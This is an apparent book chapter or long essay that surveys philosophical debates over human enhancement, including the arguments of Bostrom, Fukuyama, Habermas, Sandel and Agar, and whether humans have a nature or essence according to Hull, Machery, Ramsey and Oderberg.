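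Neither test always favours change. If everyone became four inches taller, people would need new clothes, cars and doorways, and would gain nothing obvious in return. Bostrom and Ord also acknowledge in a footnote that the test is less decisive for very large changes, which would include becoming posthuman, because a peak is much more likely to lie somewhere within a wide range than at one particular point. They suggest repeating the story, with one poisoning after another, until average intelligence is far above today's. But if the curve turns downwards somewhere along the way, a later step will do harm, and the success of the earlier steps doesn't show where. The philosopher Clarke (2016) also argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than its inventors believed. It supports a modest increase in intelligence quite well, but gives little guidance about minds that differ from ours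 as much as ours differ from those of *Australopithecus*.

### Fukuyama's Factor X

Fukuyama (2002) defended human nature on political grounds in *Our Posthuman Future*. He was already famous for arguing that history had led to liberal democracy and left no clear alternative. He thought socialist revolutions had failed because they asked people to be more altruistic towards strangers than human nature allows. He worried that biotechnology might change people in ways that labour camps and propaganda could not.

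His main argument concerns equality. In a talk about the book he quoted Thomas Jefferson's remark that nature has not made some people with saddles on their backs and others "booted and spurred" to ride them. The argument runs as follows:

1. People have equal rights because they all share a human essence, which matters more than their differences in colour, beauty or intelligence.
2. Enhancement would change that essence in some people and leave it alone in others.
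3. Enhancement would therefore destroy the basis of equal rights.

Fukuyama calls the essence Factor X. According to a review in The Christian Century, it consists of reason, moral choice, language and a broad range of emotions. The reviewer agreed with Fukuyama that rights need such a foundation but found his account of it thin.

Bostrom answered that the two premises cannot both be true on any one reading of "essence". If the essence is something specific to our biology, enhancement might change it, but equal rights can't depend on it. Like Warren, he pointed to visitors from space, who could have moral standing without being human. If the essence is the capacity for moral agency, equal rights may well depend on it, but better memory and a longer life would not take it away. He also denied that giving new beings full status would mean taking it from others. Western societies have extended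 it to women, men without property and non-white people, and no existing group had to lose its own.

This defeats the argument as stated, but Fukuyama also had a historical version that is harder to dismiss. He thinks propertied white men denied rights to others in 1776 because they believed those people lacked intelligence or the right emotional character, and that rights spread as people discovered this was false. Genetic enhancement could make such a belief true, because rich parents would buy advantages for their children, who really would be cleverer than their neighbours. (Harari later predicted biological castes of this kind.) Bostrom replies that democracies promise equality before the law, not equal ability. That is the right principle, but it can't settle Fukuyama's doubt about whether people would keep to it once the differences were large and obvious.

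In his 2004 essay *Transhumanism*, Fukuyama gave another reason for caution. He argued that our good and bad traits are connected, so altering one would alter others, with results nobody could foresee. Without aggression, he wrote, we could not defend ourselves, and "if we never felt jealousy, we would also never feel love". The claim about jealousy is doubtful, since plenty of people love without much of it. But his broader argument is a prediction about side effects, which researchers could test trait by trait, and it doesn't require a human essence.

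### The proposed treaty

George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi, American specialists in law and bioethics, went further than Fukuyama. In a 2002 article they proposed an international treaty that would make human cloning and all heritable genetic modification crimes against humanity. They reasoned that heritable changes could produce a new species, and that it and ordinary humans would probably become enemies. The posthumans might regard ordinary humans as savages "fit for slavery or slaughter", while ordinary humans might strike first out of fear. They concluded that species-altering experiments are potential weapons of mass destruction.

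Bostrom disputed both premises. He expected a continuous range of people with different modifications, overlapping with those who had none, rather than two camps. He also thought that differences in power need not lead to massacre. The tallest 90 per cent could already gang up on the shortest tenth, but they don't, because laws and institutions hold societies together.

The comparison with height is comforting but weak. Tall people are not a group with its own interests, and height does not help anyone command an army. A closer parallel is colonial empires, where one side had much better weapons and organisation and often regarded the other as inferior, and the results included slavery and slaughter. Bostrom's point about a continuum is stronger, although it depends on enhancement spreading gradually and widely. He accepted that a single being, or a small group, able to take over the planet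 would be a different matter, and gave superintelligent machines as a possible example. He wrote that anyone planning to build one should have to make a strong case that launching it would be safer than not launching it.

The lawyers' second argument was that membership of the human species is "central to the meaning and enforcement of human rights". *Humanism for personhood*, an essay from the transhumanist institute IEET, calls people who hold this view "human-racists". The insult is unfair to lawyers who were trying to prevent genocide, but behind it is Warren's objection that biological humanity and moral standing are different things. Existing treaties refer to humans because their drafters had no other candidates for rights to consider, and legislators could amend them.

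A treaty couldn't preserve the species in its present form anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the human gene pool changes with every birth and death, so a right to an "untampered genome" would mean picking one moment in the gene pool's history and declaring it sacred.

### Habermas and Sandel on designing children

In *The Future of Human Nature*, which appeared in English in 2003, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argues that parents who select a child's genes to suit their own plans could damage her freedom and her standing as their equal. He reasons that free and equal people must be able to see themselves as directing their own lives, and that a child selected in this way may find this impossible. He accepts genetic treatment of serious disease, because we can presume that the child would agree to it. But a girl whose parents gave her genes for music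 in the hope of raising a violinist can't argue with that decision as she could with their insistence on lessons. She also can't reverse roles and choose her parents' genes.

Bostrom replied that a child whose genes were chosen for her has as much choice as she would have had if she had received the same genes by chance, and perhaps more, since health, talent and self-control open up more careers than they close. He compared Habermas's worry to predictions in the 1970s that children conceived by in vitro fertilisation would suffer terrible psychological harm when they found out, which turned out to be false. He also argued that if playing Mozart during pregnancy made children more musical, nobody would ban it on the grounds that a child might one day feel "programmed".

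These are good points about how many options the child has, but Habermas was more concerned with her relationship to the people who chose for her. Parents who have paid for genes to make their child a violinist may be bitterly disappointed if she becomes an accountant, whereas genes inherited by chance don't reflect anyone's plans. Parents can put the same pressure on a child without any genetics, however, and choosing a gene for general good health doesn't push her towards a particular life. The objection is therefore strongest against parents who choose a narrow talent with a particular career in mind, and it doesn't apply to adults who enhance themselves.

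Sandel's objection, in his 2004 essay "The Case against Perfection" and a later book of the same name, is about attitudes. It goes roughly like this:

1. It is good for people to see their children and their own talents as gifts, which they did not design and do not wholly control. This makes successful people humbler and readier to help others who were less lucky.
2. Enhancement expresses a wish for mastery, and its spread would weaken that sense of giftedness.
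3. We therefore have reason to reject enhancement, even when it is safe and fair.

Bostrom replies in part that what nature gives us is often harmful, and that we are right to refuse cancer, malaria and dementia. He wrote this against Kass, and it is a weak reply to Sandel, who supports medicine. Bostrom leaves Sandel's own objection unanswered, saying only that he makes no claim about what a desire to become posthuman expresses. The reversal test doesn't answer it either. Bostrom and Ord would ask a critic of parental control whether parents should have less control than they do now. Sandel appears to think they should, since he also disapproves of parents who drill their children for sport and elite colleges. Bostrom and Ord concede that his view may pass the test.

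The second premise is the doubtful one. People who take a vaccine or wear glasses don't usually come to believe that they made themselves. An enhanced child would still surprise her parents, because genes influence character but don't determine it. Sandel offers little evidence on whether cheap enhancement would make successful people more arrogant, which is a question for psychologists. He may still be right that something valuable is at risk, but this is a better argument for restraint in parents than for a ban.

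### Agar on goods that are good only for us

Blackford explains in *Destiny and Desire* (2021) that Nicholas Agar, a philosopher from New Zealand, supports moderate enhancement, which improves capacities to levels within or close to what is now possible for humans. Agar rejects radical enhancement, which would go far beyond those levels. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he uses Albert Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's sprinting and Jeanne Calment's 122-year life to mark the human range. A genetic change that let someone run like an Olympic athlete would be moderate, while one that let her run like a cheetah would be radical.

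Agar argues that value can be relative to a species. Members of one species may be right to value experiences and ways of living that have no value for members of another. Radically enhanced people would be so unlike us that their standards would differ from ours. He concludes that even if posthuman life is excellent by posthuman standards, we have no reason to want it for ourselves, and we would be giving up things that are excellent by our own standards.

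Bostrom's description of becoming posthuman shows what Agar has in mind. Early in the process, the enhanced person stops spending weekends in the pub talking about football with old friends and finds new friends who discuss more significant things. At 170, this person plays games that combine dance, humour and virtual reality, and enjoys them more than anything in the first hundred years. Bostrom presents all of this as improvement. Someone who loves those old friends may well see it as a loss, made worse by the assurance that they won't miss their friends afterwards.

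Bostrom had already considered an objection of this kind. A critic might say that a human would gain no more by becoming posthuman than a clover would by becoming a rhododendron. He answered that people, unlike plants, have interests that depend on what they care about, and that they can care about becoming something else. He also argued that growing up isn't bad for children, even though a small child can't understand romantic love and would find much of adult life dull.

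The comparison with children helps Bostrom less than it seems to. A child has few settled commitments to betray, unlike a fifty-year-old with a marriage, a trade and strong opinions. Adults who have grown up themselves and are still recognisably human can also vouch for the result. If Agar is right, the argument from the best-placed judges fails for large changes, because posthumans would approve of their lives by posthuman standards, and the dispute is over whether those standards should count for us.

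But Agar's view has its own difficulties, because human values differ a great deal from person to person. The philosopher Jonathan Glover suggested in 1984 that we might one day reach the limits of what our brains can understand about the universe. A physicist who cares about such understanding above everything else would have a reason, by her present human standards, to accept a radically better mind. Species seems to matter little here compared with whether a change would serve or destroy what a particular person values, and two members of *Homo sapiens* can disagree about that. Agar has shown that many people could reasonably refuse radical enhancement, but not that everyone should.

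Small steps are another problem for him. If each generation enhances itself moderately by its own standards, the tenth may be radically enhanced by the standards of the first, though nobody ever made a radical choice. Blackford argues that we can only decide by our current values, but that these already include some openness to being changed. He therefore thinks that even people who welcome radical enhancement have reason to proceed gradually. This gives each generation a chance to stop, but it doesn't guarantee that the first would have approved of the result, and the same is true of ordinary cultural change.

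### Buchanan's two replies

The American philosopher Allen Buchanan criticised the appeal to human nature in two papers of 2009 and in his book *Beyond Humanity?* (2011). His first reply is that human nature includes cruelty and a readiness to hate outsiders as well as sympathy and curiosity. When we call some of these traits good and others bad, we use a standard that is at least partly independent of human nature. Knowing that a trait is natural therefore doesn't tell us whether to keep it, and Buchanan sees nothing wrong with changing the bad traits if this doesn't endanger the good ones.

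Daniel Groll and Micah Lott dispute this in *Is There a Role for 'Human Nature' in Debates About Human Enhancement?* (2015). They think Buchanan treats human nature as a list of common traits, when it should be a conception of how a human being lives and functions properly, which they call "human form". A three-legged tiger doesn't refute a biologist who says that the tiger has four legs. We know the injured tiger is defective because we have a conception of the tiger to compare it with. Similarly, cruelty might be a common human defect without being part of human form, so an appeal to human form could still guide us.

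This preserves the idea of human nature but removes its usefulness to bioconservatives. To apply it, we have to decide which traits belong to the form and which are defects, and people who disagree about enhancement will probably disagree about that too. Groll and Lott themselves say that their view, if anything, modestly supports enhancement.

In his second reply, Buchanan addresses the fear that posthumans would outrank us morally. He argues that the moral status of persons may depend on a threshold. On this view, a being is a person if it can recognise moral reasons and act on them, and every being that can do this has the same full moral status, however well it does it. The philosopher John Rawls had illustrated a similar idea with a circle, in which a point near the centre is no more inside than a point near the edge. We already accept that a brilliant judge has no greater right to life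 than a man who has trouble following her reasoning. If moral status works this way, someone with ten times the judge's intelligence would not have a higher status either.

A sceptic can ask why there should be only one threshold. We think we have crossed one that chickens haven't, and a being far above us might think it has crossed a second one that we haven't. Nobody has convincingly described what crossing a second threshold would involve, so the burden of proof is on those who believe in it. But our failure to imagine it is weak evidence against it, since a chicken couldn't describe moral reasoning. The threshold view also leaves the moral status of infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities unsettled, since they may fall below the threshold, as they did on Warren's list.

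People with equal moral status can have different legal powers. Ten-year-olds have the same moral status as adults, yet they can't vote, sign contracts or refuse to go to school, because adults think them incompetent to decide such things. Posthumans who fully accepted Buchanan's argument might see ordinary humans the same way and govern them kindly. Posthumans would then have succeeded humans without humans losing any moral status, an outcome close to the "human zoo" that Bernal imagined in 1929.

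### Which arguments depend on human nature

In *Human Nature and Human Enhancement* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher suggests that people who invoke "human nature" usually care about something else, and would do better to talk about that directly. We can use his suggestion to test an objection by removing the phrase. If the objection still makes sense, it doesn't depend on a fixed human nature, whose existence many biologists and philosophers of biology deny.

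Fukuyama's Factor X fails this test because his first premise depends on there being a shared essence. Kass's respect for the nature each species has received fails it too, as does the lawyers' claim that human rights rest on membership of the species. Agar's objection fails only in part. If no set of values belongs to humans as such, he can't say that radical enhancement is bad for humans in general, but any individual can still say it would destroy what she values.

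The other objections mostly still hold. The danger of violence between groups with unequal power is the same whether or not the groups are different species. Fukuyama's warning that human traits are connected is about the side effects of changing them. Sandel's case depends on what happens to humility and solidarity when people can choose their talents. Habermas presents his argument as a defence of the species' understanding of itself, but his central objection is that one person makes a permanent choice about another who can't consent.

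The fairness objection also survives, and transhumanists take it seriously. If only rich families can afford enhancement, their advantages will become hereditary in a new way. Bostrom and Ord reply that it would surely not have been better if nobody had learned to read until everybody could, and they suggest public health care as one way to spread the benefits. They also admit that their test is limited here. For people of average welfare, a change in either direction makes society less equal, so on this one measure the existing position is better than either change. Reading also differs from some enhancements because a literate minority can teach the rest, while a genetic advantage given to one generation's rich children would be much harder to share with adults born without it.

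## Is there a human nature to leave behind? The debate from 1978 onwards

Kass and Fukuyama wanted to protect human nature, while some transhumanists hoped to go beyond it. Both aims depend on there being a human nature, which philosophers of biology had been questioning since the 1970s. They argued against essentialism, the view that each species has properties that all its members must have and that explain what those members are like.

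The chemical elements are the standard example of things with an essence. Every atom of gold has 79 protons and no other atom does, so chemists can identify gold by that number, which also helps explain how gold behaves. Kronfeldner, Roughley and Toepfer (2014), in *Recent Work on Human Nature*, point out that a human essence would likewise have to separate humans from everything else and explain why humans are as they are.

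### Hull's argument

In *A Matter of Individuality* (1978), the American philosopher David Hull argued that a species, unlike an element, is a historical individual with a location in space and time. Gold can form anywhere and need not come from other gold, but an animal belongs to its species because of its ancestors. Richard Samuels illustrates the difference in *Science and Human Nature* (2012) by imagining an atom-for-atom duplicate of President Obama on a distant planet, unrelated to anyone on Earth. The duplicate must be human if something in Obama's make-up is what makes him human, but not if being human depends on ancestry.

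Hull drew the consequences for our own species in a 1986 paper, "On Human Nature". The whole argument goes like this:

1. A species is a branch of the tree of life, and an organism belongs to the species because of its place on that branch.
2. The members of a branch vary. Variation is normal, and nobody is a defective copy of a standard type.
3. Traits that every member of a species has, and that no other species has, are therefore rare.
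4. Where such a trait exists, it is a temporary accident. A child could be born without it tomorrow and would still belong to the species.
5. A nature is an essence, meaning a set of traits that a being must have in order to belong, and that no outsider has.
6. So humans have no nature.

Ramsey, in *Human Nature* (2023), explains the first step with a fruit tree that has grafted apple, pear and cherry branches. Shape and taste are good evidence that a fruit is a pear, but it is a pear because it grows on the pear branch. A small round fruit on that branch is an odd pear. Likewise, a rhinoceros calf born without a horn is still a rhinoceros.

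The usual candidates for a human essence fail at the third step. Some people never learn to speak. A sudden noise startles nearly everyone, but it also startles many animals, and it doesn't startle some people with damage to the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear. Nor can a gene be the essence, because, according to Kronfeldner and colleagues, no gene is found in every member of a species and in nothing else.

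A defender of essences might require only that a human have *enough* of the traits on some list. Hull replied that biologists who had tried to sort organisms by overall similarity found indefinitely many ways to do it. The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed a more careful version, in which a species is a cluster of traits plus whatever keeps them together, such as interbreeding. Kronfeldner and colleagues think its prospects are very slim. On Boyd's view, two unrelated populations could form one species, and the mechanisms he relies on operate in many species at once, so they don't show where one species ends and the next begins. Common descent already explains why people are so alike, as it does within a family, so their likeness doesn't require the hidden essence that others have inferred from it.

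Some critics dispute the idea that a species is an individual. *What is an individual*, a post on the blog Evolving Thoughts, observes that the word often means something whose parts work together, so that a football team is an individual but a roomful of people may not be. Species look more like the roomful. But this objection hardly weakens Hull's argument about humans, which depends only on the claim that ancestry decides who belongs to the species.

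Hull's argument is compatible with people having much in common, and with limits on what upbringing can make of them. *Homo sapiens* is still real on his account, as a branch of the evolutionary tree that began at some time and can end. Hull didn't think his argument put human rights at risk either. He asked why people must all be essentially the same to have rights, and said he would stay suspicious of talk about human nature until someone answered.

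The argument does imply that no improvement is enough, by itself, to make someone stop being human. A child with human parents and a heavily edited genome is born on the human branch, however clever she turns out to be. If people like her formed a branch of their own, they could still become a new species, but their separation would make them one, even if they were duller than us. The argument also implies that extinction is final. If *Homo sapiens* died out and an engineer later built perfect copies of us from raw chemicals, the copies would not be *Homo sapiens*.

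### Three attempts to save the concept

Most of Hull's critics accept his account of species but reject his fifth step. Ramsey remarks that people who call lions aggressive by nature usually mean that lions tend to be aggressive, and would still call a placid lion a lion. Perhaps human nature can also be something looser than an essence.

In *A Plea for Human Nature*, Machery (2008) defines human nature as the set of properties that humans tend to have as a result of the evolution of their species. It includes walking on two legs, speech, and the care of children by both parents. It excludes the belief that the son of a god died on a cross, because only about one person in six holds it. It also excludes the belief that water is wet, which nearly everyone holds, because people learn it by touching water. Evolution contributed to that belief by giving us the sense of touch, but Machery requires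 the trait itself to have an evolutionary history, meaning that it developed out of some older trait. Shame probably qualifies, as a modified form of an emotion that the common ancestors of humans and great apes already had.

This is compatible with everything Hull said about species. A person can lack parts of human nature, and there is nothing wrong with that. Other animals can share parts of it, and it can change. But this concept is too modest for what Fukuyama or the transhumanists wanted, because it doesn't determine who is human. Someone could lose a great deal of human nature and still be as human as anybody. Oddly, if geneticists gave everyone a new sense, that sense would be universal but would not belong to human nature, at least at first, because it came from design rather than evolution.

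The Cambridge philosopher Tim Lewens objected to both of Machery's requirements in 2012. One of them, that most people must have the trait, seems to exclude anything typical of only one sex, such as any evolved preferences in a partner that only men have. Machery (2012), in *Reconceptualizing Human Nature*, replied that such traits belong to the nature of men, which includes all of human nature plus the traits specific to men. If differences between the sexes counted as human nature, he argued, it would be arbitrary to leave out differences between regional populations, and then between families, and the concept would end up including everything and being useless. This is a fair reason to draw a line somewhere, but it shows that his definition is convenient more than that it is correct.

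The other requirement is that the trait should result from evolution. Ramsey (2012), in *How Human Nature Can Inform Human Enhancement*, sided with Lewens on this point and posed a dilemma. If a trait need only result *partly* from evolution, almost everything qualifies. If it must result *only* from evolution, any trait with a mixed history is excluded, such as the ability of some adults to digest milk, which spread among peoples who kept dairy herds. Machery answered by separating the evolution of organisms from the evolution of cultures. Knowledge of the rules of football has only a cultural history, so it is not part of human nature. He accepted that imitation would also be excluded if the psychologist Cecilia Heyes is right that people learn to imitate. His answer is consistent, but it means that a finding about infants could exclude from human nature a capacity as central to human life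 as imitation.

Samuels defines human nature as the set of mechanisms that produce the typical patterns in how people think and behave, rather than as the patterns themselves. People speak thousands of different languages, for example, but the mental systems that let them produce speech may be much the same everywhere, and those systems could explain both what languages share and how they differ. Human nature then again has one of the two roles of an essence, which is to explain what people are like. Samuels gives up the other role, which is to determine who is human. He calls the mechanisms a causal essence, but says that unusual or borderline members of a kind may lack its causal essence and still belong to it.

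It is hard to know which mechanisms are typical of the species. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other has them pointing inwards. Psychologists widely assumed that a bias in everyone's visual system caused this, but Samuels himself notes that people's susceptibility to the illusion depends a good deal on the surroundings in which they grow up. Other supposedly universal mechanisms may depend on those surroundings too. Enhancement raises a further problem, because an engineer might copy or replace a mechanism. If a device does the work of the brain's language system, it is unclear whether its owner still has the mechanism or has lost it.

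For Ramsey, human nature is the whole collection of patterns across the lives that people now alive have actually had and all the lives they could have had in other places and cultures. One such pattern is that people who give birth very probably go on to produce milk. Ramsey thinks it is a mistake to sort traits into those that belong to human nature and those that don't.

An obvious objection is that this account counts far too much as human nature. North Americans who drive tend to keep to the right, and Australians to the left, but surely neither habit is part of human nature. Ramsey agrees, but replies that human nature does include the pattern that people who grow up with certain roads, lessons and customs come to drive on a certain side. A chimpanzee given the same lessons almost certainly wouldn't drive at all, so the pattern reveals something about humans.

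The reply works, but the concept remains extremely wide. Ramsey says that we learn about human nature even from a trial of a blood-pressure drug, because it shows what happens to people who take the drug. The same must hold for a memory implant. If a woman alive today could have one, her life with the implant is already among her possible lives, and by accepting it she would show us more of human nature without leaving any of it behind. Children with edited genomes would be different, since they would be new people, and their possible lives would change the overall pattern.

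### Whether so wide a concept is any use

Lewens concluded in 2012 that biology supports only a very permissive notion of human nature, which covers all the reliable dispositions of the species as a whole. He thought this notion offers no ethical guidance about enhancement and implies that people have already altered human nature many times. Because most of us find the older, Aristotelian idea of a species' proper nature so tempting, he thought it better not to mention human nature in the enhancement debate at all.

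Ramsey agreed that we can't use human nature to decide which traits are natural and so worth preserving or aiming at, and that it generates no moral principles. But he thought it could help in practice to show which traits people might be able to enhance, because some traits change readily when one earlier condition changes, and what the side effects would be. It can, but the help comes from particular findings in medicine and psychology. A doctor who knows what a drug does to memory and sleep learns nothing more by hearing that these effects are part of human nature.

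The same biology is a problem for opponents of enhancement. Powell (2012), in *Human nature and respect for the evolutionarily given*, criticises the idea that each of us has a "given" biological potential that human intervention can distort. Speech shows why this idea is doubtful. A child learns to talk only if other people talk to her, so there is no linguistic ability that she would have had if everyone had left her alone. Ambitious parents can still do a lot of damage, but their critics have to identify a harm to the child and can't rely on a departure from her natural potential.

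Lewens (2024), in *Why Human Nature Matters and The Quest for Human Nature*, reviewed two books from that year that try to keep the concept without tying it to any list of biological facts. In *The Quest for Human Nature*, Marco Nathan argues that debates about racial equality and transhumanism can't begin without some notion of human nature, although nobody can define it. Lewens replies, much as Danaher had, that we can ask directly whether it is wise to change people's attention span, empathy or heart function, and in whom and by what means. Saying that one is for or against "changing human nature" doesn't specify whether the change would involve gene editing or less sugar in drinks.

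In *Why Human Nature Matters*, Matteo Mameli describes human nature as all our important traits and differences. He holds that their importance depends on our social and political aims, so human nature can change as those aims do. He also suggests that common humanity may be something people construct, with the right institutions, rather than discover. Lewens admires the book but prefers the term "the human condition", which more easily suggests a varied and changing population. If Mameli is right, whether our descendants have left human nature behind will depend partly on which of our traits they consider important, and they may well disagree with us.

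### Oderberg's rational parrot

All these philosophers accept that humans have no essence of the traditional kind. Oderberg believes that they have one, and that for this very reason nobody could ever leave it behind. He argues as follows:

1. What an organism is depends on its form, meaning its structure and the way it characteristically functions.
2. The human form is that of a rational animal. An animal has a living body with senses, and a rational one is also capable of abstract thought, which brings with it language, plans and a moral life.
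3. Any being of which both things are true is therefore human, whatever it looks like.
4. A superhuman would be cleverer, stronger or longer-lived than we are, and a difference of degree never makes a new species.
5. So any superhuman with a body would be human.

In his view, only God or an angel, meaning a mind without a body, could be both superior to humans and different from them in kind, and technology can produce neither. He adds that an uploaded person would be no exception, since she would need senses and some sort of body to interact with the world.

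Oderberg's argument depends mainly on its third step, which he defends with an old example. John Locke discussed a parrot that could hold a simple conversation. He thought a truly rational parrot would be a person but not a man, because our idea of a man includes a body of a certain shape, and Leibniz agreed. Oderberg gives the parrot the full range of human conversation and has someone disguise its voice so that it sounds like a middle-aged woman. People who then see the parrot may ask how anyone could think it was human, and Oderberg asks in return how anyone could think it was a parrot. The creature makes plans, puzzles over its life and understands right and wrong, all of which shape how it lives far more than its feathers do. He concludes that it is a human being who looks like a parrot.

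Oderberg then goes much further and imagines Glog, a creature with three heads full of liquid hydrogen and a round body of clay. Glog feeds on helium and talks in microwave pulses, which we could interpret with the right detector. If it is rational, it will wonder about us much as we wonder about it. Oderberg would call Glog human too, and he argues that if Glog is human, an engineered descendant with a better memory certainly is.

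The weak point is the first step, the claim that form and not ancestry makes an organism what it is. Oderberg defends it by comparing biology with chemistry. Chemists classify hydrogen by its structure and behaviour, even though physicists know a good deal about how it formed after the Big Bang, and he sees no reason why biologists should do otherwise. He says genes matter only for what they do. When researchers found that a common laboratory worm was really two species that looked alike but had different DNA, he thought the discovery important only if the worms also differed in some function, such as their resistance to poisons.

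But organisms, unlike atoms, inherit their form. The bones in a bat's wing correspond to those in a human hand because both species inherited them from a common ancestor. A biologist who classifies by descent can therefore explain such likenesses, whereas a hydrogen atom's history explains nothing about it that its structure doesn't. Since the 1980s, biologists have defined groups larger than a species by ancestry rather than form. One of Oderberg's own examples is that any vertebrate that lives in water and has gills as an adult is a fish. According to *Biological Species*, however, biologists no longer recognise fish as a proper group, because the last common ancestor of all fish was also an ancestor of every land vertebrate.

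There is less agreement about how to define a species. *Biological Species* cites one count of 22 definitions in use and a later count of 28. Some biologists define species by interbreeding, others by descent, ecological role or form. Philosophers also disagree about what sort of thing a species is, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on species. Oderberg can therefore say that his definition is one among many, or that he is doing metaphysics, over which biologists have no authority. But then biology doesn't support him either, and "human means rational animal" becomes a proposal about how to use the word "human".

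Oderberg's view also has difficulty with a baby whose brain damage is so severe that she may never be capable of abstract thought. Oderberg can say that she is a rational animal whose capacities are damaged, like Groll and Lott's three-legged tiger. But we need some reason to regard her as a damaged rational animal and not as an undamaged animal of another kind, and the natural reason is that her parents are human. Ancestry would then determine what kind of animal someone is, at least for the people whose status is most in doubt.

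The fourth step has a similar problem. Our distant ancestors could not reason abstractly, and as far as we know each generation differed only slightly from its parents. Either rationality appeared complete in a single child, or many differences of degree added up to a difference of kind. If differences of degree added up in this way once, we need an argument that they could not do so again. Oderberg argues that nothing lies between rational animals and angels, but this will persuade mainly those who already believe in such a hierarchy.

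Even if Oderberg is right about everything, the forecast in *Homo Deus* could come true. He accepts that Glog differs from us in an important way, and he classes it and *Homo sapiens* as two varieties of the species rational animal. One variety can replace another, so *Homo sapiens* could disappear, as Harari says, and there would still be humans in Oderberg's sense.

### Hayles and Braidotti on who counted as human

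Scholars in the humanities approached the question through the history of the idea. N. Katherine Hayles began *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) with Moravec's story of the robot surgeon, which struck her as a nightmare. She asked how intelligent people had come to believe that a mind could leave its body and remain the same. She traced the belief to the 1940s and 1950s, when engineers and mathematicians learned to treat information as a pattern that stays the same whether it travels by wire or on paper. Some researchers then began to think of people in the same way.

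Hayles also thought the mind the surgeon was supposed to be saving was the self of liberal political theory, an independent individual who owns himself and his abilities and makes his own choices. At best, she argued, this described a minority of people with the wealth and leisure to see themselves that way. Moravec therefore kept the part of the old picture that she most distrusted and discarded the body. She wanted people to live with intelligent machines and still accept that humans have bodies and die.

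In *The Posthuman* (2013), the philosopher Rosi Braidotti made the political case more forcefully, arguing that "the human" had never been a neutral description. European thinkers modelled it on a figure like Leonardo da Vinci's drawing of a perfectly proportioned man, and ranked women, colonised peoples and animals below him. Being human was in practice a privilege that only some people had. On this view, transhumanists who propose to improve the human have already assumed which human they mean and what counts as improvement.

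Plenty of evidence supports the historical claim. In 1906 the Bronx Zoo exhibited Ota Benga, an African pygmy, alongside an orang-utan and a parrot. Bernal's phrase "the humanity that counts" and Huxley's concern for the quality of people fit Braidotti's description well. Kronfeldner and colleagues report that scholars of gender and disability make a similar complaint, that theories of human nature have led people to regard those with unusual traits as less human.

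The critique is much weaker as an objection to the claim that humans *will* be succeeded. We can't learn from the history of a word whether anyone will build a machine that outperforms people at everything, or lengthen life to 170 years. Hayles's point about the body is more relevant to the forecast. Human thought may depend on having a human body, and if it does, uploading would fail or produce a very different mind. But that is a question for neuroscientists, and we can't answer it by studying how people came to believe in uploading.

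Giving up the category altogether also creates a difficulty. People treated as less than human have usually protested that they were human, and that protest relies on the idea Braidotti wants to question. Nathan similarly argues that movements for equality need a notion of shared humanity. Hull's question suggests one way out, since people may be able to claim equal rights without first proving that they are all the same.

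### A gene-edited lineage, an artificial brain and a robot

The differences between these accounts are easiest to see in particular cases, such as three imagined beings in the year 2300. Mara belongs to a people whose ancestors edited their children's genomes for ten generations. Her ancestors changed all the traits that Powell, Kahane and Savulescu (2012) list as possible targets, from disease susceptibility to complex mental abilities and psychological dispositions. She can't have children with anyone whose genome is unedited. Tomas had ordinary parents, but surgeons have replaced most of his brain with devices. The third being is a robot that reasons, talks and maintains itself. It has no human ancestor, and its designers didn't copy anyone's brain.

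| Account | Mara | Tomas | The robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hull: descent | Not *Homo sapiens* if her people have become a separate branch | Human, because of his parents | Not human, whatever it is like |
| Machery: common evolved traits | Descent decides; she has whatever evolved traits her ancestors left alone | Human, though he may lack some typical traits | Not human, even if it has similar traits, since they have a different origin |
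| Samuels: mechanisms behind typical traits | Descent decides; she shares human nature as far as the mechanisms survive | Human; he shares human nature if a device can be the same mechanism | Not human, though engineers could imitate the mechanisms |
| Ramsey: patterns across possible lives | Descent decides; if she is still in the species, her possible lives help form the pattern | Human; this was always one of his possible lives | Not human, so its existence is no part of the pattern |
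| Oderberg: rational animal | Human | Human, as long as he can reason | Human, if it really reasons and its body does what an animal's does |
| Hayles and Braidotti: a historical category | No fixed answer; it depends on who draws the line, and for what purpose | No fixed answer, though Hayles would doubt that the new parts leave his mind unchanged | No fixed answer; its exclusion would need a justification too |

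Machery, Samuels and Ramsey give the same verdicts as Hull because their theories describe what humans are like and rely on biology to determine who is human. Lewens and Powell don't offer a separate test. The verdicts in Mara's column are the least certain. Her inability to have children with unedited people isn't enough to put her in another species. Oderberg mentions California's Ensatina salamander, which lives in a chain of neighbouring populations. Those at the far ends can't interbreed, yet biologists have treated the whole chain as one species. If Mara could have children with moderately edited people, and they could have children with unedited ones, her people would be in the same position. If everyone had edited their children at the same pace, no second branch would have formed.

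Even if Mara belongs to a new species, she may still be human in a wider sense. Kronfeldner and colleagues note that the word can cover a larger group than *Homo sapiens*, including Neanderthals. A biologist could then accurately say that Mara is as human as a Neanderthal was, but that probably wouldn't tell her what she would want to know.

On Hull's view, Tomas belongs to the species because of where he came from, and no operation can change that. But once the surgeons have replaced the rest of his brain and then his body, it is no longer clear that the organism his parents produced still exists. The theory of species does not address that, and the question becomes whether a person survives when only the pattern does, which Moravec and Parfit disagreed about.

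Hull and Oderberg contradict each other about the robot, although they could agree about every detail of how it works, because they are answering different questions. Hull asks which lineage a thing belongs to, while Oderberg asks whether it lives and thinks in the way that he considers most important about us. Warren would have called the robot a person but not human, and anyone who adopts her vocabulary can accept most of what both men say about it.

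### Restating the forecast without an essence

If humans have no essence, some versions of the succession claim have no definite meaning. One is that people will improve themselves until, at some level of ability, they stop being human, but there is no such level because ability never made them human. The idea that humanity will leave its nature behind has the same problem, unless the speaker explains which traits will go. So does Humanity+'s definition of the posthuman, which becomes a prediction about how people will use the word "human". Harari's claim that *Homo sapiens* will disappear when technology re-engineers the mind also has a problem if he means that a certain sort of mind makes someone *Homo sapiens*.

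The claim can instead be about descent, predicting that the human branch will die out, or that it will split and only the new part will survive. This is clear enough for a biologist to check, but it misses most of what people find interesting, since *Homo sapiens* could flourish however much its members' abilities changed. Saying that our descendants will replace us is not enough either, because the descendants of everyone now living will do that within about 120 years whatever happens to technology.

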